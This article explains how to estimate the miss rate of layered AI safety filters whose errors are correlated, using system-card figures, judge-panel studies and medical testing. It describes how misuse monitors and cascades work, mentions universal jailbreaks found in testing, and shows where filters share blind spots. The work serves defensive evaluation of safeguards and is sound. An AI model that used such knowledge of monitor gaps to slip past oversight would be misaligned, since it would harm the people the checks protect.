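# Estimating the miss rate of layered AI safety filters whose errors are correlated

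## What is the miss rate of a layered filter?

A safety filter is an automatic check that flags an input, output or action of an AI system as harmful. Engineers also call it a guardrail classifier, monitor or layer. A filter can check the user's request before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, or the actions of an AI agent, which is a model that runs commands, browses the web or edits files on its own. Operators of large AI services commonly use several filters at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The miss rate of this layered filter is the share of harmful items that none of its filters flags.

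A layered filter's miss rate depends on how much its filters' misses overlap, as well as on their separate miss rates. Two filters that each miss one harmful item in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same items. Most of the statistical methods for telling these cases apart come from medical and veterinary testing, where researchers have long had to evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them with.

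### The basic quantities

Suppose a service handles 100,000 items in a day, 100 of them are truly harmful, and a single filter scores every one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The filter's sensitivity (usually called recall in machine-learning papers) is the share of harmful items it flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, or 10%. Its specificity is the share of harmless items it leaves alone, here 98,901 out of 99,900, or 99%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 0.1%. With prevalence this low, even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Only about one in twelve flagged items here is harmful.

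The system miss rate is the same kind of fraction, with the whole arrangement in place of the single filter:

system miss rate = harmful items that the arrangement fails to stop ÷ all harmful items

Both numbers in that fraction depend on knowing which items are harmful. In practice, analysts use a reference label, which is a judgment they treat as the truth and usually get from careful human review.

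### An example deployment

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a language model released in September 2026, describes a layered system in some detail. The innermost layer is the model, which OpenAI trained to refuse harmful biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests. OpenAI trained the biological refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards".

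A two-tier misuse monitor scans messages in every conversation with the model. First, fast topic classifiers determine only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them use the model's activations, the internal numerical states it produces while generating text. If any topic classifier flags the content, it goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a model trained to place a response in a taxonomy of threats. The safety reasoner blocks responses in the high-risk categories. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while the model is writing. When one fires, the system pauses output to the user until a separate check confirms or dismisses the alarm.

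Agents get a further monitor, which reads the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions, and can pause or end the conversation. This monitor runs while the agent works, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI's Chat Completions API does not have it. Finally, accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human, who can restrict or ban them.

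OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for several parts of this stack, each from a different test set. For refusals alone, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe biological prompts and 0.970 for dual-use prompts, which involve knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. The prompts came from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) and real use.

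The report on the earlier GPT-5.6 models is more useful for the misuse monitor, which had the same two-tier design then. In it, OpenAI put the monitor's recall at 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It calls these figures "end-to-end", but they cover only the monitor's topic classifiers and safety reasoner combined, not the model's refusals or the action against accounts. OpenAI deliberately made the test set hard by mixing borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in production.

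An outside test comes closer to measuring the whole system. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its own set of requests against Astra with safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that this configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Refusals included outright blocks and answers that a jury of models judged to have no substance. The system miss rate on that set was therefore 17.1%, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the earlier models. This rate covers only the test requests and doesn't reflect anything that account review would have caught later.

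### Any-flag and all-flag arrangements

Filters combine in two basic ways. A chain of blocking filters uses the any-flag rule, or OR rule, which blocks an item if at least one filter flags it. If we add a second filter to the one in the table, and it also catches 90 of the 100 harmful items, a harmful item gets through only if both filters miss it, so the pair misses between 0 and 10 items. False alarms can increase, though, because the pair blocks every harmless item that either filter flags. If the new filter also has a specificity of 99%, the pair blocks between 999 and 1,998 harmless items.

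In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute scores every item and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger filter, which makes the final decision. The system blocks an item only if every filter flags it, which is called the all-flag rule, or AND rule. In a cascade, the same two filters miss between 10 and 20 harmful items, because an item gets through if either filter misses it. But they block at most 999 harmless items, and the stronger filter runs on only 1,089 items instead of 100,000.

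Adding a layer can never raise the system miss rate in an any-flag chain and can never lower it in a cascade. People build cascades to save computation and to avoid blocking harmless users.

Real systems mix the two. Leaving aside the extra checks for agents and high-risk uses, the rule for an Astra conversation is roughly:

stopped = model refuses OR [(any topic classifier flags) AND (safety reasoner flags)]

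The topic classifiers follow the any-flag rule among themselves, and the topic stage forms a cascade with the safety reasoner. That cascade and the model's refusals work as an any-flag pair. A harmful answer gets out if the model complies and either all the topic classifiers fail to recognise the subject or the safety reasoner misjudges the response. Improving the safety reasoner does nothing for items that never reach it, so the whole monitor's sensitivity cannot exceed that of the topic stage.

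In medicine, "serial testing" usually means that only patients who test positive on one test go on to another, and that the doctor makes the diagnosis only if both are positive. This is the all-flag rule, or cascade. Blocking filters also run one after another, but an item moves on only if the earlier filter has *not* flagged it, and a single flag is enough to stop it. The medical term for this any-flag rule is "parallel interpretation", even when the tests happen on different days. A reader who applies an epidemiology textbook's formula for "serial tests" to a chain of blocking filters will therefore get the result for the all-flag rule instead of the any-flag rule. The terms any-flag and all-flag avoid this confusion because they describe the decision rule, not the order of the filters.

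### What counts as a miss

Two analysts can report very different miss rates for the same system without either making a mistake, because the phrase "harmful items that the arrangement fails to stop" leaves much unspecified.

The measured miss rate probably depends most on the choice of traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two figures on harassment for the model without its outer layers. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17.8% of its outputs on a benchmark built from cases OpenAI's models had handled badly, and in an estimated 0.056% or so of conversation turns on a sample resembling ordinary traffic. Neither figure is a filter's miss rate, but the roughly 300-fold difference suggests how much a change of test set can affect a measured rate.

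Astra's biology figures are further evidence of this. Extra layers under the any-flag rule can only reduce misses, but the safeguarded system did worse on SecureBio's requests than the model alone did on OpenAI's prompts. The two organisations must have tested different things, perhaps partly because they disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

Deliberate attackers produce another kind of traffic. While testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used automated search to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and 0% after further fixes. The 0% applies to only that one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had more inside information than a real attacker would have, found universal cyber jailbreaks in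 every round of its own testing, often within hours.

The miss rate also depends on the unit of counting. Filters score messages, but harm often takes a whole conversation or longer. If one flag ends a conversation, a filter that misses many single messages may still stop most harmful conversations early. If one harmful answer is enough to do the damage, a single miss makes the whole conversation a miss, and the miss rate per conversation can be far higher than the rate per message. OpenAI uses this stricter count in one of its jailbreak tests, where the model succeeds against an attacker with *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. For biological misuse by novices, OpenAI worries less about a single response slipping past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. It also warns that a user can assemble a harmful workflow from individually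 permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. A miss rate per message doesn't count such failures, because no single message is harmful.

Severity raises a similar problem. The plain miss rate treats all harmful items alike. A weighted version gives each harmful item *i* a weight *wᵢ* for how bad it is:

weighted miss rate = (sum of *wᵢ* over missed items) ÷ (sum of *wᵢ* over all harmful items)

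The filter misses 10 of the 100 harmful items in the table. Suppose the most serious item has weight 100 and the other 99 each have weight 1. If the filter misses the most serious item, the weighted miss rate is 109/199, or 55%. If it catches that item, the rate is 10/199, or 5%. The weighted rate may be closer to what a safety team cares about, but it is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on a few items. SecureBio's count is unweighted, and in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied considerably in risk.

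The miss rate also depends on whether sending something to a human counts as catching it. The monitor that OpenAI runs on its own coding agents grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and at the time of GPT-5.5 human reviewers mainly read what it had graded 3 or 4. OpenAI tested the monitor on 63 transcripts that staff had labelled as borderline cases of severity 3. The monitor gave 98.2% of them a grade of at least 2, but only 69% a grade of at least 3. The miss rate on those transcripts is therefore under 2% if any grade of 2 or more counts as a catch, but 31% if only the grades that reviewers mainly read count. A reviewer who reads a transcript must still judge it correctly, and soon enough to prevent harm.

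Last, the analyst has to decide whether the model's own refusal is a layer. If it is, the harmful items are harmful *requests*, and the system stops one when the model refuses it or a filter blocks it. If it isn't, the harmful items are the harmful *responses* that refusal training failed to prevent, and these are likely to be odd or cleverly disguised cases. A filter's sensitivity could therefore fall after the model improves, even if the filter hasn't changed, because the easy cases no longer reach it. Either definition is defensible, but an analyst who measures a filter's sensitivity on requests and then applies it to these responses will probably underestimate the miss rate.

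### Why the system miss rate is hard to observe

The direct way to measure the miss rate would be to have people read a random sample of what the system let through and count the harmful items. But as the system improves, they would have to read more items to find each miss. In the table, the filter passed 98,911 items, 10 of them harmful, so a reviewer would read nearly 10,000 items on average for each miss. If a second blocking filter left only 2 misses, that figure would rise to about 49,000.

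The low prevalence in the table is realistic. When OpenAI simulated 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, its internal monitor flagged 42 of them, or 0.083%, at severity 3 or above. Because serious harm is so rare, labelled examples of it are scarce. OpenAI calculated one of the monitor's recall figures, 97.6% at severity 3, from 21 real transcripts, running each through the classifier ten times.

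Human reviewers mostly look at items the filters have flagged. This is a sensible use of their time, but it reveals a lot about false alarms and very little about misses. Layering also hides whether the filters would have agreed, because an item that one filter blocks may never reach the next, and an item that the topic classifiers pass never reaches the safety reasoner. A service can measure this agreement by shadow running, which means having every filter score an item even when an earlier one has already blocked or passed it, though this gives up the computation that a cascade is meant to save.

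If filters missed harmful examples independently, a team could measure each filter's miss rate separately on a set of known harmful examples and multiply the rates. The result can be far too low when misses are correlated, as the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor suggest. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports a recall of 80.6% overall, 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for the model's generated text. It doesn't explain how the three figures relate, but the overall recall is higher than the other two, which suggests that a conversation counts as caught if either part is flagged. If all three cover the same conversations, multiplying the two miss rates, 25.1% and 20.2%, predicts that about 5% of harmful conversations escape both checks. The actual share was 19.4%, so checking the prompt as well as the generated text removed almost none of the misses. Heavy overlap is to be expected here because the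 same monitor checks two parts of one conversation. Filters trained separately may overlap less, but a team can't tell how much less from that fact alone.

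## How does correlation between filters change the combined miss rate?

When two filters' misses are correlated, the probability that both miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between the misses. A positive covariance therefore raises the combined miss rate of a blocking chain and lowers that of a cascade.

### Two filters

Write m₁ and m₂ for the two miss rates, and Se₁ = 1 − m₁ and Se₂ = 1 − m₂ for the sensitivities. Over harmful items, the covariance (cov) is the amount by which the share that both filters miss exceeds m₁m₂. A blocking chain fails only on the items that both miss, so under the any-flag rule:

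system miss rate = m₁m₂ + cov

A cascade succeeds only on the items that both filters catch. That share is 1 − m₁ − m₂ plus the share that both miss, which simplifies to the formula for the all-flag rule:

system sensitivity = Se₁Se₂ + cov

Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017) use the same pair of formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* to combine blood and faecal tests for an intestinal disease of sheep. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) point out in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that the accuracy is the same whether the tests run together or one after the other.

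A covariance is hard to interpret alone because its possible size depends on the miss rates. Analysts therefore usually rescale it to the miss correlation, phi (φ):

cov = φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If φ is 0, the misses are independent. If it is 1, the two filters miss exactly the same items.

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful items, the square root is 0.09, so a φ of 0.4 gives a covariance of 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. That φ is realistic for some AI filters. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a median of 0.43 among pairs of language models judging an agent's actions, using the stricter of two ways of counting misses.

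| System miss rate | Independent misses | φ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking chain (any-flag) | 1% | 4.6% |
| Cascade (all-flag) | 19% | 15.4% |

Both columns add up to 20%. The two miss rates always add up to m₁ + m₂, because an item that both filters miss gets past both arrangements, while an item that only one filter misses gets past only the cascade. Correlation therefore lowers the cascade's miss rate by as much as it raises the chain's.

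The second filter catches 90% of what the first one misses when their misses are independent, but only 54% when the correlation φ is 0.4.

The proportional error from assuming independence grows as the filters improve. If each filter missed only 1% of harmful items and φ were still 0.4, the chain would miss about 0.41%, whereas multiplying the filters' miss rates gives 0.01%. That estimate is too low by a factor of 40, compared with 4.6 for the weaker filters.

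Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms, and it must be measured separately over harmless items. If the filters tend to raise false alarms on the same items, a blocking chain stops fewer harmless items than independence predicts, and a cascade stops more. Suppose each filter has a specificity of 99% and φ among harmless items is 0.4. The chain's false-alarm rate falls from 1.99% to 1.59%, and the cascade's rises from 0.01% to 0.41%. On the 99,900 harmless items in the earlier table, the cascade would stop about 406 instead of 10. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the two harmful effects of positive dependence, which lowers the sensitivity of the any-flag rule and the specificity of the all-flag rule.

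So if we assume independence, we overestimate how well a blocking chain catches harmful items and how well a cascade spares harmless ones, which is what each is meant to do well.

### Why phi usually cannot reach 1

Two filters can miss exactly the same items only if they miss the same number of them. If one misses 10% of harmful items and the other 20%, they can share at most the first filter's 10%, and the second must have another 10% to itself. Putting this largest possible overlap into the formula for φ gives, when m₁ is the smaller miss rate:

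maximum φ = √(m₁(1 − m₂) ÷ (m₂(1 − m₁)))

The maximum φ is 0.67 for miss rates of 10% and 20%, but only 0.20 for miss rates of 1% and 20%. In the second case, a measured φ of 0.2 means that the weak filter catches nothing the strong one misses, though a team might think the overlap is small. Yang therefore reports each φ both as a raw value and as a fraction of its maximum.

φ also has a lower limit, because the share of items that both filters miss cannot be negative. For two filters that each miss 10%, φ cannot fall below about −0.11. At that limit, the chain's miss rate would drop from 1% under independence to zero, while the highest possible correlation would raise it to 10%. For filters with low miss rates, correlation can therefore raise the combined miss rate far more than it can lower it.

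### A bowel test done twice

The same arithmetic applies to repeated medical tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed 1,309 patients with symptoms who took a faecal test for hidden blood twice. Ten had bowel cancer according to hospital records. A doctor who investigates anyone with at least one positive result uses the any-flag rule.

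The first test detected nine of the ten cancers, a sensitivity of 0.900. The second test detected eight of the same nine and missed the one that the first had missed, so the pair's sensitivity was still 0.900. An equally sensitive second test with independent misses would have raised the pair's sensitivity to 0.990. The φ among the cancer patients was 0.667, the maximum possible for miss rates of 10% and 20%.

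Ten cancers are too few to show that the misses are correlated. The evidence for correlation is one patient whose cancer both tests missed. The first test missed only that patient and the second missed two of the ten, so there was a 20% chance that they would overlap by luck. The confidence interval for the pair's sensitivity runs from 0.596 to 0.982.

The evidence from the 1,299 patients without cancer is much stronger. The first test gave 129 of them a false alarm and the second gave 111. If the false alarms were independent, about 11 patients would have had both, but 63 did. The pair's specificity was therefore 0.864, better than the 0.811 expected under independence but worse than the 0.901 of a single test. In this group of patients, the repeat test added 48 false alarms and detected no additional cancers.

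Different products can also make correlated errors. Böttcher and colleagues examined published results for nine rapid COVID-19 antibody tests on blood from people with confirmed infections. On average across the 36 pairs, both tests detected an infection 1.42 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If two tests each detect 60% of infections, that factor would mean that both miss 31% of infections instead of 16%.

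### Three filters

With three filters, even perfect knowledge of every pair does not settle the system miss rate. Suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful items and each pair jointly misses 4.6%, as in the example above. The share that all three miss can still be anything from 0 to 4.6%. Here are the two extremes, for 1,000 harmful items:

| Number of filters that miss the item | Items, if no miss is common to all three | Items, if every shared miss is common to all three |
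| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 838 | 792 |
| Exactly one | 24 | 162 |
| Exactly two | 138 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 46 |

In both columns, each filter misses 100 items, and each pair of filters has 46 of those misses in common. A blocking chain of all three filters misses nothing in the first column, but in the second it misses the same 46 items as the first two filters alone.

The algebra shows what is missing. For three filters with the same miss rate m and the same covariance in each pair, the formula is:

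share that all three miss = m³ + 3m × cov + three-way term

The three-way term measures whether all three filters fail together more often than their pairwise overlaps imply. Mathevon and colleagues include such a term in their formula for three tests. Setting it to zero here would give a combined miss rate of 1.18%, which looks precise but is only one of the possible values.

As the number of filters grows, pairwise correlations leave out more of the information needed to calculate the combined miss rate. Five filters have five miss rates and ten pairwise correlations, but describing how often each combination of them fails takes 31 separate numbers. Readers therefore can't calculate the miss rate of the whole stack from a study that reports only a matrix of pairwise correlations. To measure it, researchers have to count the items that every filter missed.

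### Difficulty alone creates correlation

Filters can miss the same items because they share training data or an underlying model, but filters with nothing in common except their task can do so too, because some items are harder than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a request in transliterated Telugu, an Indian language. If the classifier that checks inputs can't parse it, the one that checks outputs can't either.

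Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of correlated failures for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed that versions written independently don't necessarily fail independently, as engineers had often assumed they would.

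Their argument carries over to filters. Let p(x) be the chance that a filter misses harmful item x. A trained filter may always give the same verdict on the same item, so the chance comes from how it was built: p(x) is the proportion of all the filters a given development process might have produced that would miss x. Now draw two filters independently from that process. On the particular item x, both miss with probability p(x)², so for any one item their misses are independent. Averaging over all harmful items gives:

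joint miss rate = mean of p(x)² = (mean of p(x))² + variance of p(x)

The first term on the right is the product of the miss rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all items are equally difficult. In this model, the covariance in the two-filter formula equals the variance of difficulty.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The coins don't affect each other, and one result helps predict the other only because it gives evidence about the condition. Similarly, a miss by one filter suggests that the item is hard.

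The effect can be far larger when failures are concentrated in a small part of the traffic. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. The most common input makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of the traffic. Two independently chosen programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. Safety filters may well face a similar distribution, with many blatant requests that almost any filter would catch and a few well-disguised ones.

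### A running example

We can calculate the combined miss rate exactly for an invented service that handles 1,000,000 items, of which 10,000 are harmful. Of the harmful items, 8,000 are easy to detect, and each filter misses 2% of them. The other 2,000 are hard to detect, and each filter misses 42% of them. Within each group, the filters' errors are independent. No filter flags a harmless item. The analyst sees the filters' verdicts but doesn't know which items are easy or hard.

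The expected numbers of misses under the any-flag rule are:

| Filters in the chain | Easy items missed | Hard items missed | System miss rate | Rate if misses were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 160 | 840 | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 3.2 | 352.8 | 3.56% | 1% |
| Three | 0.06 | 148.2 | 1.48% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the filters' individual miss rates underestimates the combined miss rate by a factor of 3.6 with two filters and nearly 15 with three, because the first filters catch almost all the easy items. Hard items make up a fifth of the harmful traffic but 84% of what one filter misses and 99% of what two miss. Each filter after the second therefore misses about 42% of the items that reach it, which is its miss rate on hard items, rather than its overall miss rate of 10%.

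The φ between any two of these filters is 0.28, which many people would call a weak correlation. Even if φ is known exactly, the formula without the three-way term gives a three-filter miss rate of 0.87%, which is little more than half the true rate.

The verdicts of these filters are correlated even among harmful items, so the filters are not conditionally independent in the usual sense. Their verdicts are unrelated only when one also knows whether the item is easy or hard.

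The correlation depends on the traffic as well as the filters. Suppose attackers learn what works, and every harmful item becomes hard. Difficulty no longer varies, so φ falls to zero and multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer. But each filter now misses 42% of harmful items, and two together miss 17.6%, about five times as much as before. A team that watched only the correlation would think its defences had improved. Eckhardt and Lee warn against inferring dependence from a high failure rate or independence from a low one. The dependence comes from variation in difficulty between items.

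### Filters built in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the filters come from the same kind of development process, so that the same items are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If method A produces filters that miss item x with probability pA(x), and method B produces filters that miss it with probability pB(x), the formula becomes:

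joint miss rate = (mean of pA) × (mean of pB) + covariance of pA and pB

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. If the second filter in the running example instead missed 12% of the easy items and 2% of the hard ones, it would still miss 10% overall, but the pair would miss only 0.36%, less than if the filters were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They think a weaker benefit is more plausible, in which many of the same items are hard for different methods, but not to the same degree.

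Software experiments have found that combining programs improves reliability, but also that their failures are correlated. In the best-known experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than independence would allow. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Results varied a good deal, and some single programs were more reliable than some of the groups. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied the same theory to programs written by 14 language models. Pairing programs improved reliability, especially when they came from different sources, but correlated failures remained.

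The theory describes averages over all the filters that a method might produce, so it cannot give the miss rate of the particular filters a service has installed. It does show why a filter's own miss rate is a poor guide to its value in a blocking chain. Suppose the team in the running example can add a second filter. One candidate is of the same kind as the first, misses 10% of harmful items, and would leave a system miss rate of 3.56%. The other misses 30% of harmful items but is equally likely to miss easy and hard ones. It would leave a system miss rate of 3%, so it is the better addition despite its higher miss rate. If it missed 40%, the system would miss 4%, and the team should choose the candidate that misses 10%.

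## Do real AI safety filters miss the same inputs?

Language models that check the same items tend to miss the same ones, even when the models come from different companies. A filter that works differently, such as a list of text patterns, can share far fewer of their misses, though there is less evidence for this. A filter whose misses are nearly independent of theirs may still miss too much to be useful.

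### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

Yang tested five filters that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. One was a rule layer of 174 text patterns that match dangerous commands. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang ran all five on 560 actions that a filter should block.

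Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both missed 29 of the 560, or 5.2%, compared with about 6, or 1.1%, if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed more on its own, 13.4%, but it shared only 7 misses with Opus, or 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. A team already running Opus would therefore have gained more from adding the rules than from adding Haiku, although Haiku is the more accurate filter.

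The other pairs showed the same split. The miss correlation φ ranged from 0.15 to 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and from −0.04 to 0.04 for the four pairs that matched a judge with the rules.

Yang could not show that the rules and the judges miss actions independently. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. Independent misses give a ratio of 1. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang decided to accept independence if the 90% confidence interval lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, which had only two misses in common, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as too weak because two judges whose misses were plainly correlated also passed it.

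The near-zero correlation also comes from pooling three sets of actions. The median φ between the rules and a judge was −0.08 on the set used to tune the rules, and 0.09 and 0.10 on the other two. These values are small, and Yang found no significant association after allowing for differences between the sets. But there could still be a weak positive correlation that is obscured by pooling.

All these results count an action as caught if the filter flagged it for human review. This choice affects GPT-5.5 most, because it flagged 47 of the 560 actions for review, while the other judges each flagged between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions, by far the lowest rate of any judge. Counting review as a miss raises its rate to 9.8%, which is unremarkable among the judges.

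Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by this choice, though some of them changed more in size than in direction. In all five, GPT-5.5 looked better when review counted as a catch. For example, it seemed to catch 21 actions that all three Claude models had missed, but it had blocked only 13 of them outright. When only outright blocks counted, the judges' misses were more uniformly correlated, with φ between 0.33 and 0.60, while the rules' correlation with them stayed near zero.

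### How many independent filters is a group worth?

Yang turns each joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent filters that would let through the same share of harmful items, if each had the group's average miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the filters' miss rates, or √(m₁m₂) for two filters. Two independent filters score 2. Haiku and Opus, which each miss 10.5% and jointly miss 5.2%, score about 1.3.

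Complete overlap does not always score 1. At the largest possible overlap, the joint miss rate equals the smallest of the filters' miss rates, which gives the lowest possible score, or floor:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The floor, which is the score for complete overlap, is 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. It rises as the rates move apart, so a score means little without it. On one set of actions where the rules did badly, the rules and Haiku scored 1.76. Complete overlap would have scored 1.58, so 1.76 doesn't show that the two filters were nearly independent.

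Over all 560 actions the floors are low and the contrast is clear. These are Yang's figures on the stricter count:

| Filters | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 2.09 | 1.06 |

Four judges together were worth less than the rules and any one judge.

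Studies of judge panels, in which several language models vote on the same question, use a different measure, the *effective number of judges*. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of mean φ, the formula is:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had ten judges choose the better of two answers. The judges were five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), each used with two styles of prompt. Their mean correlation was 0.21, and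 they were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

The effective number of judges describes how steady a panel's average vote is. Averaging the votes of ten independent judges cuts the variance to a tenth of a single judge's, but Hossain and colleagues' ten judges cut it only to about 1/3.5. The researchers point out that an effective number of about 3.5 doesn't mean three or four judges could replace the ten, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

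The effective number of filters doesn't predict the miss rate of a blocking chain either. For Haiku and Opus, φ is 0.43 and the effective number is 1.40. Treating them as 1.40 independent filters that each miss 10.5% gives a joint miss rate of 4.3%, but the actual rate is 5.2%.

The average correlation can fall even as a panel becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that only some of the judges share by changing which answers counted as correct. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the implied effective number of independent judges from 3.4 to 6.0, but the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

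The judges in both panels chose between labels or answers rather than filtering harmful content. Their errors include every kind of wrong choice, whereas a filter misses only when it passes a harmful item. The figures 2.18 and 3.51 therefore can't be applied directly to safety filters. The clustering of errors is more relevant. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

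These studies also found that a popular remedy, using models from different companies, helped little. Kohli found a mean correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are newer and stronger than Kohli's judges. The three models averaged 92% accuracy on one set of answer pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five weaker open-weight judges. For agent filters, Yang added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 between it and the other four judges on the stricter count.

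### Low correlation is not enough

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that reducing error correlation does not necessarily reduce the number of shared errors, because that number also depends on how often each model errs. The correlated pair in the earlier example jointly missed 4.6% of harmful items, but two independent filters that each miss 30% would jointly miss 9%.

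Yang's rule layer had this problem in areas its rules had not targeted. It missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the three sets, but 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the third, which covered cloud services and other untargeted areas. A filter with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other filter misses, even if the two are independent. On one of the first two sets, pairing the rules with a judge beat pairing two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the stricter count, but it did so in only one on the third set.

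Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services. The new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, although they would look worthwhile in a test of the rules alone, because they cut the rule layer's miss rate over all 560 actions from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. The original rules had caught between 17 and 28 of the actions that three judges missed, depending on which three, while a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13.

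### Filters and the model's own refusals

Filters can catch the same requests as each other, and also the same requests that the model they protect already refuses. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, put 647 harmful requests to the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B in several wordings, taking eight responses to each. In the wording that drew the most answers, the model complied at least once with 340 requests and refused the other 307 every time. Karne then tested seven filters, four that read the text of the request and three that read the model's activations. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measured its recall separately on the 340 requests and the 307.

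| Filter | What it reads | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |

Every filter did better on the requests that the model would have refused, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.4. If refusal counts as a layer, this is a correlation between layers. The attention probe missed 55% of the requests and the model answered 53%, so if the two layers were independent, 29% would get past both. The actual share was 41%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.49.

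The gap also changes which filter looks best. The attention probe caught 45% of all 647 requests and Qwen3Guard caught 40%, but Qwen3Guard caught more of the requests that the model answered.

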